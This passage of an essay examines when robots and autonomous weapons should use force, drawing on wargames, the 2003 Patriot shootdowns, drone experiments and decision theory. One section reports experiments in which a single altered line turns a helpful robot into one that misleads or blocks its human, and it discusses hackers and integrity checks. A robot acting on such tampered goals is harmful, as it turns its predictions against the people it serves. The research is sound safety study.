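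This kind of doubt can also arise when humans use force. Lin-Greenberg writes that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's permission and nearly triggered US strikes on the island's air defences.

### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organization, used a wargame to explore what these machines might do in a crisis. The lead researcher, Yuna Wong, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China is the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all of them have artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and RAND found that they used this choice to signal resolve.

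Fukuda's article gives the moves in order:

| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| The US launches a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system | Little effect, because the carrier is old-fashioned |
| Japan and the US hold exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous | China watches |
| On its AI's instructions, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The US is bewildered, and the blockade fails |
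| China uses submarines, AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port | An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks |
| Japan and the US send forces to hunt the submarines | China shoots down uncrewed aircraft |
| Japan and the US sink a crewed Chinese submarine | First human deaths |
| China fires missiles at the Japanese and US fleets | Damage and casualties, and the fleets withdraw |

China then declared victory and the game ended. The US side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

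Before the game, the researchers wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The sinking of the submarine ended that possibility. Wong says the first deaths "really raised the temperature", and that the machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

Fukuda traces the escalation to two misunderstandings. The Americans could not work out what a one-ship blockade was meant to achieve. China may also have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk because nobody would die, but the attacks helped persuade Japan and the US to sink a crewed submarine, which is inadvertent escalation in the sense defined above.

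According to Fukuda's account of RAND's analysis, escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can call a halt and losing machines matters less than losing lives. It is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. In the wargame, China came close to this riskier arrangement by leaving many decisions to AI while sending a crewed submarine. Japan and the US did roughly the reverse, which was safer but let China control the pace of events.

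The game is weak evidence that speed itself causes escalation. RAND lists inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among its findings. In Fukuda's account, however, the decisive step came when Japan and the US judged China's behaviour unacceptable, a judgement they could also have made if the ships had been crewed. There was no second game in which both sides had only ordinary forces, so nobody can tell how much the machines contributed. Different players might also have stopped earlier. RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends more games, which seems right. The game does show that informed people can escalate unintentionally, by a plausible route, from an incident involving an empty cargo ship to a missile attack on a fleet.

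### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The evidence is firmer on what happens when people must quickly judge a machine's warning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 (CNAS, 2017). Three aircrew died. Patriot's radar and software detect and classify targets largely automatically, but the Patriot crew decided to fire on the Tornado.

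The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs that case. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was heading straight for the battery. The system sent the aircraft an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and it launched a missile that killed both men in the Tornado.

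The inquiry found no single cause. The factors it listed included these:

- The Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, so a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
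- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognizing false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But to wait, they would have had to ignore their training and what looked like a missile aimed at them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules of engagement, but that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

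The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance over the whole 30-day campaign. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and probably stopped every one, so operators had good reason to trust it when the target really was a missile. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, more than 4,000 for every missile. With missiles so rare among the objects in the sky, even a tiny error rate was enough to produce false alarms. The designers had expected heavy missile attacks, in which largely automatic operation makes sense. The board recommended giving operators more control.

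Giving operators more control would help only if they also had better information. The operators who fired on the Tornado already made the final decision, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check. The board also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

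A third incident more closely resembles the imagined encounter between two drones. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Automatic tracking was enough to make one part of the armed forces attack another.

None of these mistakes widened the war, since the victims and the people who fired were on the same side and could investigate together. If the Tornado had belonged to a neutral country, its government would have had to decide whether to believe the shot was an error, possibly without access to the Patriot crew or the wreckage.

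### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Using robots might also make a conflict less likely to spread, because destroying a robot doesn't kill a crew. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduces his experiments with these two cases. Real incidents differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, so he ran seven short wargames that differed in only one way. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to teams of three to five. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally. Four teams learned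 that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and all four people on board had died.

The four teams that lost a drone chose measures such as a diplomatic protest, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, and none recommended a military strike. Players on these teams joked about the loss, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel on one of the three teams that lost a crew said that the gloves were off. All three of those teams recommended strikes on Katunian targets, and two also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

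Seven games are too few for much statistical analysis, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but they allow a rough check. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be in the crewed games is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent.

He then gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers, who picked a response from five options ranging from no action to a limited air strike. They too preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This held even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

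Lin-Greenberg's teams dealt with a single incident. In RAND's game, the loss of uncrewed aircraft followed a blockade and the sinking of a cargo ship, and came just before the sinking of a submarine. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated attacks on drones could eventually provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones.

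His experiments also cover only part of the effect of using robots in war, because the machine was always the one attacked. When a robot kills somebody, the other side's government has the usual reasons for anger and retaliation. And because remote pilots control Predators, the players never had to consider whether a machine had acted without orders.

Leaders may destroy more drones if they expect little retaliation, and Lin-Greenberg says another of his wargames demonstrated this. Leaders may also send drones where they would not risk a crew. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report on a talk he gave, describes this as a moral hazard that lowers the threshold for starting a confrontation. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, accepts that drones make conflict more frequent but argues that each operation is less likely to escalate.

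Whether drones make the world safer depends on how much they reduce the chance that an incident escalates and how much they increase the number of incidents. Suppose that crewed aircraft would lead to 10 incidents a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of serious escalation, for an average of one escalation a year. If drones halve the chance but triple the number of incidents, the average rises to 1.5. If they increase the number of incidents by only half, it falls to 0.75. These figures are invented, and the wargames can't be used to estimate real ones because they start after the aircraft has been sent.

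### The drone campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The explosive drones in Haiti have killed bystanders, but neither they nor the drones in Ukraine provide much evidence about the dangers in RAND's game. Human pilots control these drones, so they don't exchange fire faster than people can follow. Neither case is a good test of whether a drone strike can start a war, either, because Haiti's campaign targets gangs inside the country, and Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war.

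Outsiders have trouble establishing even basic facts about weapons that choose their own targets. Lin-Greenberg notes that data on new military systems are often secret. The full Defense Science Board report on the Patriot is classified, and according to its public summary, the investigators often lacked the data to identify exact causes, even though they were examining their own country's equipment. An opponent trying to interpret a strike within hours would know far less.

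*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes reducing this uncertainty through an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. States would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. If a drone fired by mistake, the other government would have someone to ask before it fired back, though the agreement would not prevent the mistake itself.

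## Why does a correct decision procedure not guarantee a good outcome?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules of engagement and still killed two allied airmen. Better rules might have saved them, but no rule can prevent every bad outcome, because some are due to chance.

Suppose a man is standing on a high ledge and a robot has to decide whether to grab him. If the robot leaves him alone, he has a 40 per cent chance of falling. If it grabs him, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving him and a 5 per cent chance of dragging him over the edge. Grabbing is clearly the better choice, even though it will kill some of the people a robot tries to save this way.

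Over 100 such cases, inaction would lead to 40 deaths and grabbing to 5. If the grab fails equally often whether or not the person was about to fall, about two of those five people would have died anyway. The other three would have stepped back from the ledge unharmed if the robot had stayed away. So the robot saves 38 people and kills 3, and nobody can tell afterwards which of the five deaths it caused.

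Whether a robot should grab someone on a ledge depends on the chance of a fall as well as on the robot's skill. If only 3 per cent of people on ledges fell, a robot that grabbed everyone on a ledge would kill more people than it saved. Even a robot that grabs only when it should has a 64 per cent chance of causing at least one death in 20 grabs.

### What makes an act right, and how to choose it

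Whether it was right to grab a man who then died is an instance of a more general question that philosophers have debated for decades, mostly in connection with act-utilitarianism. This theory holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Critics objected that nobody can work out all the consequences before acting. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. Having the best consequences could make an act right even if trying to calculate them is a poor way to choose.

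Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, develops the idea that someone can be committed to producing the best results without calculating the results of each decision, because habits and rules may work better. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, goes further, arguing that people who judge acts by their consequences should make most of their decisions by following rules.

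A rule such as "never push anyone within two metres of a drop" would sometimes stop a robot from making a rescue that would have worked. But if the robot predicts poorly near drops, following the rule might save more lives overall than deciding each push by its predicted result.

A case devised by the philosopher Frank Jackson shows how much the best choice can differ from the one that would produce the best result. Smith (2011) gives a version with numbers in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*. Jill, a doctor, must choose among three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug B will partly cure him. Of drugs A and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which.

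| Choice | Possible results and their values | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Drug B has the highest expected value, which is the sum of each result's value multiplied by its probability. Almost everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe it, even though she is certain that one of the other drugs would turn out better.

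A robot might find two people struggling on a ledge and be unable to tell which of them is trying to throw the other off. Holding the attacker would end the danger, but holding the victim could be fatal. Squeezing between them might be the best choice, even though the robot could be sure that holding the attacker would work better. Someone who later watched a recording and knew who the attacker was might say the robot should obviously have grabbed him, but the robot didn't have that information when it chose.

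Some philosophers conclude from Jill's case that an act is right if it has the highest expected value. Smith is not convinced, because the same argument also works against expected value. In her own example, Harry, a doctor, doesn't know the probabilities of any result. A reliable colleague tells him that leaving his patient untreated does not have the highest expected value. But each of the two treatments could leave the patient without the use of a hand, while the worst that could happen without treatment is much milder. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would leave the patient untreated. This follows the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

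Minimax can lead a robot to use force. At the hole, the consequence engine scored a fall as 10 and a collision as 4. If the hole might be covered, standing still could score 0 or 10, while a collision always scores 4. A robot following minimax would therefore hit the woman even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that the hole was open. If the robot's designers added the possibility that the collision could kill her, both options would have a worst score of 10, and minimax would not favour either one.

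Expected value is also hard to calculate. In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, Feldman (2006) notes that Jill would have to list every option, every possible result of each one, and a value and a probability for every result. He found a website listing at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, so combinations and doses alone would give her well over a million options. A robot can calculate faster than Jill, but it faces the same problem with less time, so in practice it has to examine a few options over a few seconds and estimate their values. The procedure would be correct with accurate values, but errors in the estimates don't always cancel out.

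### Judging a choice by its result

If two identical robots with the same software each grab a man on a ledge, one man may live and the other may die. The robots made the same choice for the same reasons, but most people would probably be harsher on the company whose robot grabbed the man who died.

Philosophers discuss this tendency under the name "moral luck". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), it occurs when we can correctly judge someone morally even though much of what we judge them for was outside their control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel showed in the 1970s that our everyday judgements seem to commit us to accepting moral luck. Yet most of us also accept that people don't deserve blame for things they can't control.

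Williams describes a fictionalized version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family for Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great artist. Williams thinks we judge the decision differently depending on whether he succeeds. In another example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and the brakes fail on both cars, but only one car has a child in front of it.

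1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2014) finds none of the usual solutions to the problem of moral luck entirely satisfactory. Williams accepted that luck can't affect moral judgement in a narrow sense, but argued that it can affect broader ethical judgement, which he considered more important.

Both drivers were careless, whereas the makers of the ledge robots may have done nothing wrong. The death still matters because a bad result is evidence about the procedure. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the robot's grab fails 5 per cent of the time, as its maker claims, or 50 per cent of the time. If the robot's first grab kills someone, the investigator should think the higher figure is ten times as likely as the lower one. If the robot had already made 200 grabs with 10 deaths, one more death would change little. Whether a single death discredits a robot therefore depends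 mainly on how much people already know about it.

### The optimizer's curse

Bad luck roughly evens out over many cases, but a robot that picks the option with the highest estimated value can also make repeated errors in the same direction. An option can look good because it is good or because the robot has overestimated it, so choosing the highest estimate tends to favour overestimates. Smith and Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published an overlapping analysis a year after theirs.

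*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces an example in which three options are equally good, and the estimate of each is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 units on average. With 10 options, the average overestimate is 1.54 units.

When an agent chooses the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is at least as high as the agent's estimate for the option that is really best. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's. The chosen option's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. This difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

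The effect matters most for force when doing nothing is the right choice. Suppose a robot can choose among 30 interventions, about as many actions as the laboratory version of the consequence engine simulated. Each one is truly one unit worse than standing still, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The robot knows the value of standing still exactly. Any single intervention has a 15.9 per cent chance of looking better than standing still. The chance that at least one of the 30 does is:

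1 − (1 − 0.159)³⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent

So the robot almost always uses force, even though standing still would always be better. The best-looking intervention appears, on average, about one unit better than standing still, but it is really one unit worse. The mistake becomes more likely as the robot gets more options. It would happen 16 per cent of the time with only one intervention to consider and 82 per cent of the time with 10.

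Real errors are often correlated, because one wrong belief can affect many estimates at once. If the robot thinks the woman is lighter than she is, it will misjudge every push in a similar way. Correlation reduces the number of separate chances for an intervention to look good by accident:

| Correlation between the errors | Chance that at least one of 30 interventions looks better than standing still |
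|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | about 71% |
| 1 | 15.9% |

Complete correlation between the errors removes the curse, because the estimates are all too high or too low together and choosing the highest no longer favours overestimates. But the shared error remains. A robot that wrongly believes the hole is open will overestimate the value of every way of stopping her, and comparing the options will not reveal the mistake.

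The curse also weakens when some options are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the gap is one unit, the same size as the typical error, the agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 units on average. If the gap is three units, it picks correctly 98 per cent of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07. The original paper had put the first overestimate at 0.22 because of a simulation error, so the curse fades more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported.

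They recommend treating each estimate with suspicion and combining it with what the agent already knew. Suppose records of earlier interventions show an average result one unit worse than standing still, with a standard deviation of one. The robot's new estimates also have a standard deviation of one, so it should take the midpoint between each estimate and −1. It would then intervene only if an option looked more than one unit better than standing still. In the 30-option example, this would cut the chance of a wrongful intervention from 99.4 per cent to about 50 per cent. If the earlier results varied less, the robot should trust its new estimates less, which would reduce that chance further.

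This remedy needs records, and a robot that has rarely used force doesn't have many. Ben-Haim raises the general problem by asking where the probabilities would come from. The alternative he suggests is to set a minimum acceptable result and pick the option that can withstand the largest error and still reach it. For a single option, a simple measure of this robustness is:

robustness = (estimated value − minimum acceptable value) / typical size of error

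Suppose a shove has an estimated benefit of 3 and a typical error of 2, while blocking someone's path has an estimated benefit of 2 and a typical error of 0.5. An action's robustness is the amount by which its estimated benefit exceeds the required minimum, divided by its typical error. If the result must only be no worse than standing still, the minimum is 0, so the shove has a robustness of 1.5 and the block has a robustness of 4, and the robot should block. If designers instead required a benefit of at least 1.8, the shove would score 0.6 and the block 0.4. Designers who require more benefit from a rescue can therefore lead a robot to choose rougher and less predictable methods.

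### Many robots deciding separately

A procedure that is safe enough for one robot can become dangerous when several robots use it in the same place, because a single mistake is enough to hurt someone. Suppose each robot has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a friendly scuffle for an assault and grabbing someone. If five robots watch the same scuffle and make independent errors, the chance that at least one intervenes is 4.9 per cent. With 20 robots it is 18 per cent, and with 100 it is 63 per cent. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

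If the robots voted and at least three of the five had to agree before intervening, the chance of a mistaken intervention would fall from 4.9 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. But this figure also assumes that the robots' errors are independent, and robots that run the same software will often make the same mistake. Voting also works badly when only one robot has a clear view, because four robots standing behind a van could outvote the one that can see a knife.

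Several robots can also interfere with one another in a real rescue. If one robot approaches the woman at the hole from the left and another from the right, each may predict that she will step away from it into clear space. Instead, they may trap her between them or push her forwards. Each prediction would have been sound if the other robot had stayed still. The robots could avoid this problem by sharing their plans, provided that they can communicate and their makers have agreed on a common format.

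### When people learn what the robot will do

People also change their behaviour once they know how a robot behaves. Suppose that, without a robot, 10 people a month would walk into a hole. A robot that stops 90 per cent of them would prevent nine falls. But if people came to rely on the robot and stopped looking, perhaps 60 a month would head for the hole. The following table uses the consequence engine's scores of 10 for a fall and 4 for a collision.

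| Situation | Falls | Collisions | Total danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Robot, and people are as careful as before | 1 | 9 | 46 |
| Robot, and six times as many people are careless | 6 | 54 | 276 |

In the last row, the robot is as accurate as in the row above and still prevents some falls, but it hits so many people that the total harm is nearly three times as high as with no robot. On these scores, the robot does more harm than good when 22 or more people a month are careless. The figures are invented, and people might become more careful if they disliked being hit by a robot. A trial lasting a few days couldn't show whether they would, because people would still be learning what the robot does.

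Other people may exploit the robot. If a security robot always leaves its post to help someone in danger, a thief can have a friend pretend to be about to fall into a fountain. The robot would be right to respond every time, since it can't be sure that the friend is pretending, but the thief would still succeed. Designers could make the robot less predictable, but that would make it harder for everyone else to stay out of its way.

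### Changing one line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) tested what happens when someone alters the decision procedure itself. They reused the Ethical Layer and two Nao robots from their earlier experiments, with one robot again standing in for a human.

This time the robots played a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two positions on the floor served as response buttons, one correct and one incorrect. The robot knew which was correct, but the human didn't. The robot could do nothing, go to either button or point to either one. As before, it scored the predicted result of each action, but now it gave one score for the human and one for itself. Each score was higher the further that player would end up from the incorrect button.

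The 2016 version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* shows the line that determined how the robot used these scores:

- Helpful robot: total = human's score
- Competitive robot: total = robot's own score
- Aggressive robot: total = −(human's score)

The robot then chose the action with the highest total. Vanderelst and Winfield ran each version six times, three with the human starting towards the correct button and three with her starting towards the incorrect one. The helpful robot left her alone when she was right and waved its arms towards the correct button when she was wrong. The competitive robot went to the correct button whatever she did, and blocked her way if she was going there too. The aggressive robot pointed her to the incorrect button when she was right and did nothing when she was already heading for it.

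Vanderelst and Winfield admit that this is hardly surprising, because helping and harming someone both require predicting what will happen to her. Their experiment does not show how often anyone would tamper with a real robot. It also involved no force, since the robots never touched each other and the human always followed the robot's advice. But the same logic applies to force, because a robot that can predict how a push will move a man on a ledge can use that prediction either to keep him there or to send him over.

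A technician could also make the change by mistake, so Vanderelst and Winfield advise against letting users or support engineers adjust a robot's ethics. They worry most about hackers, who might alter a whole fleet of driverless cars at once. They argue that cars without explicit ethical rules would be much harder to turn into weapons, because an attacker couldn't change their behaviour by altering a few rules. That may be too optimistic, since an attacker who controls an ordinary car's steering doesn't need ethical software to do harm. Their argument is stronger for subtle harm, such as a robot that always reaches a certain kind of victim slightly too late.

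One defence against hacking is to make the robot check its ethical rules with a secure server. In the 2016 version, a failed check would disable the robot, but in 2018 Vanderelst and Winfield suggested that it should carry on without its explicit ethics. Either response could be dangerous if the robot uses force, because a disabled robot might fall on somebody and one without its ethics might still be strong enough to injure people. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that such checks would stop a determined hacker.

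### Why machine ethics can't give a guarantee

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build ethical behaviour into machines. In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) argues that the field can make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but can never guarantee it. He attributes this to the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent and the complexity of the world.

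Programmers have no agreed account of ethics to build into a robot. For this reason, Winfield and colleagues gave their robot no rule for choosing between two people in danger. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) doubt that any single account of ethical behaviour would satisfy every philosopher, let alone the public, but they add that societies can reach compromises through courts, votes and public consultation. A robot could follow such a compromise, but people who had voted against the compromise might still consider some of the robot's actions wrong.

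A robot has limited computation, so it must choose an action before it has considered every possible result. The consequence engine predicted only 10 seconds ahead, so it couldn't account for an injury that would appear a minute later. Faster computers will help, but every extra second of prediction and every extra person in the scene multiplies the number of possible results. Examining more options can also make the final choice worse if the estimates don't improve, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

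Even a robot with unlimited computing power couldn't predict every outcome of its actions, because it can't calculate the effects of things it doesn't know about. Cruise's designers had good reasons to make a stopped robotaxi move out of traffic, but a car following that rule dragged a woman along the road.

Brundage also argues that solving the technical problem wouldn't ensure good results for society. The owner of a perfectly ethical robot could still use it in a harmful plan that the robot had no information about, or the robot's arrival could change people's behaviour, as in the example of the hole.

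The argument against guarantees is convincing, but it also applies to people. Surgeons, firefighters and police officers can't guarantee good outcomes, yet we still expect them to act. No option guarantees the safety of the man on the ledge. A fairer test is whether the robot's procedure does better than the available alternatives over many cases. Brundage concedes that machine ethics may sometimes help, which leaves open the possibility that it does.

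Cave and colleagues distinguish ethically acceptable behaviour from ethical reasoning, which they value mainly as a means to better behaviour. A cash machine that doesn't cheat its users, for example, behaves acceptably without any ethical reasoning. On this view, a robot gets no credit for sophisticated weighing of harms if a railing around the hole would protect people better.

### What a fair test would require

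A test should compare the robot with a trained person, a robot that only shouts a warning and, where possible, a railing, as well as with doing nothing. Comparing it only with doing nothing would make the test too easy, because almost any rescuer is better than none when somebody is about to fall.

Researchers would also have to measure what happened to people. The robot's own estimates can't serve as evidence of its success, because the optimizer's curse makes them too favourable to the actions it chose. Once the robot has grabbed a man, nobody can observe whether he would otherwise have fallen, so researchers would have to compare groups of similar cases. It would be wrong to let people fall for the sake of an experiment, but researchers could randomly assign some sites or shifts to a robot that grabs and others to one that only calls out.

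The number of cases is a serious obstacle. By the usual statistical standards, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two death rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, needs about this many cases in each group:

cases per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Researchers would need about 430 grabs of each kind to distinguish a grab that kills 5 per cent of people from one that kills 10 per cent. Deaths in ordinary restraint are much rarer, so differences in death rates take far more cases to detect. If human police cause roughly one death for every 3,000 people they use force on, showing that a robot halves that rate would take about 141,000 cases for the robot and as many for the police. In a small trial, 60 grabs in a row without a death would only just rule out a 5 per cent death rate.

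The trial would have to last long enough for people to get used to the robot, and include as many robots in one place as the operator plans to use. Averages could also hide important differences. For example, a robot might save more adults than a human rescuer would but injure more children, and someone would have to decide whether that counted as better.

A software update can change the procedure and make some earlier results irrelevant, so a company that updates its robots every month might never collect 141,000 comparable cases. Researchers could learn more quickly by counting bruises, falls and near misses, which happen more often than deaths. But a robot that causes fewer bruises won't necessarily cause fewer deaths, particularly if the deaths come from rare mistakes such as holding someone too long.

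## Is it safer if robots never use force on people?

A manufacturer that can't collect 141,000 comparable cases still has to decide what its robots may do. The simplest rule is that they never use force on anyone. A looser rule would let them use force to keep a person away from a hazard, and a still looser one would let them defend somebody from an attacker. Each loosening allows more rescues but requires the robot to interpret more of the scene before it acts.

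### No force at all

A robot that never uses force on people can't grab the wrong person, and a false alarm leads to little more than an unnecessary warning. Engineers can build much of this rule into the hardware by giving the robot weak arms and no weapon, and they don't have to predict how a street fight will develop. People who know the robot is harmless have no need to defend themselves against it, and a hacker who takes control of it can do less damage.

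The Policing Project wants a moratorium on all force by police robots, including less-lethal force, while researchers study the effects. Its reasons include the risk that weapons will misfire and injure bystanders, the weak oversight of American police, and laws that often shield officers from liability.

Supporters of less-lethal robots reply that an officer at a safe distance could use a robot's pepper spray instead of a gun. If so, a ban could lead to more deaths. This argument is persuasive for an armed standoff in which police would otherwise shoot. It is weaker for everyday patrols. Few encounters on patrol threaten anyone's life, and judging by the London trial, carrying a stun gun may lead to more force of other kinds.

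A robot may also be able to hinder an attacker without touching him. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) analysed how 150 men behaved when playing a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the scene of a 1999 massacre. Each man had five minutes to shoot as many simulated students and teachers as he could. In most sessions, a robot on each of the two floors tried to interfere. Some robots raced to where software predicted the shooter would be in five seconds, while others followed five metres behind him.

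| Robots' behaviour | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robots | 35.2 |
| Get in the way | 32.1 |
| Get in the way, with lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Stay back, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Get in the way, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The most disruptive robots reduced the number of victims by 46.6 per cent, and smoke seems to have mattered most. Robots that only got in the way made no clear difference, since chance could easily explain the fall from 35.2 to 32.1 victims. Robots that stayed back and released smoke used no force, yet the shooters they followed hit about 30 per cent fewer people than shooters who met no robots. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 100 experiments. Moving in close may have helped further, but the difference between the two smoke groups was not statistically significant.

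The robots operated in ideal conditions, with constant access to the shooter's location and sensors that never failed. A real attacker might ignore a robot or destroy it, and McClurg acknowledges that smoke could slow people trying to escape. The group without robots also appears to come from an earlier study, which makes the comparison less reliable. The experiment is a good reason to test distraction before force, but a school can't use it to predict how many lives a robot would save.

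A robot that is banned from using force can still cause harm, because people can run into it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) describes a man named Chaney speeding up in his wheelchair to get round a delivery robot. The robot detected him close by and came to a full stop, which its operator calls its "fail-safe state", and he slammed into it. He says his chair has malfunctioned ever since. Even switching off a walking robot can be dangerous, because it may fall on someone.

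The main drawback of a ban is that robots couldn't rescue people when doing so takes force. In the example of the ledge, grabbing saved far more people than it killed. People could easily overlook this drawback. If a man dies in a robot's grip, investigators will examine the robot, but if he falls while a robot stands nearby, they may record an ordinary accident.

### Force to keep a person from a hazard

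The Policing Project's own rules leave room for some rescues, through their exception for search and rescue and for keeping people from a hazard.

This kind of force is easier to justify than most because the person who bears the risk also gets the benefit. The woman at the hole may be bruised, but she avoids the fall. Nobody has to decide whether her safety matters more than someone else's, and she would probably consent if there were time to ask.

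Many hazards are easier for a robot to recognize than an attack, because it doesn't have to work out what anyone intends. A hole or a railway line also stays in the same place, so an operator can mark it on a map and test the robot there with padded dummies. If the robot makes a mistake, it will usually have blocked someone who was about to stop anyway, but even a mild push can cause a serious fall.

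The harder cases involve people who know about the danger and want to go ahead. An electrician may need to reach a live cable, and a climber may have chosen to stand on a ledge. A robot that blocks them protects them from a risk they have accepted, and a struggle near the edge could make that risk worse. The robot could reduce this problem by warning people first and letting them pass if they say they understand. It would then use force only on people who don't respond, such as a small child or someone looking at a phone.

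"Hazard" can also be interpreted broadly. A police force could describe a road full of demonstrators as hazardous and send robots to block a march. An operator could prevent this by listing specific dangers in advance, such as open shafts and moving trains, but the robot would then not respond to any danger missing from the list.

The exception doesn't clearly cover stopping an attack. A robot that stands between a man and a hole protects the man it blocks, but a robot that holds an attacker puts him at risk to protect somebody else.

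### Force to defend a victim

The roboticist Martin Cooney and his colleagues argue for going further in *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*. They define robot self-defense as force a robot uses to protect a person in its care from an attacker, when the danger is immediate and the person can't safely retreat. The term doesn't cover a robot that protects only itself, because its owner can repair or replace it.

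An attacker chooses the time and place, and usually picks someone who seems weaker. The victim loses more time working out what is happening, and bystanders have to consider their own safety. The police may be too far away to arrive in the few seconds the victim has. A cleaning robot or a driverless car might already be there. Cooney and his colleagues have in mind machines like these, whose main job is unrelated to security.

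They would permit force only if the threat is under way or about to begin and the robot cannot deal with it any other way. Force must also be likely to cause less harm than doing nothing, and the robot must have good reason to trust both its reading of the scene and its ability to stop the attack. In a scene they imagine for 2044, a car first tries to block a man armed with a knife. A humanoid caretaker then pushes him back and holds him until police take control of the robot remotely.

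If robots could meet these conditions, forbidding them to use force would be hard to defend. If a robot could safely hold a man's arm to stop him stabbing someone but only watched, it would protect the attacker and let the victim be hurt. The Amsterdam footage also suggests that physically holding people back often works, at least for a few seconds and when humans do it.

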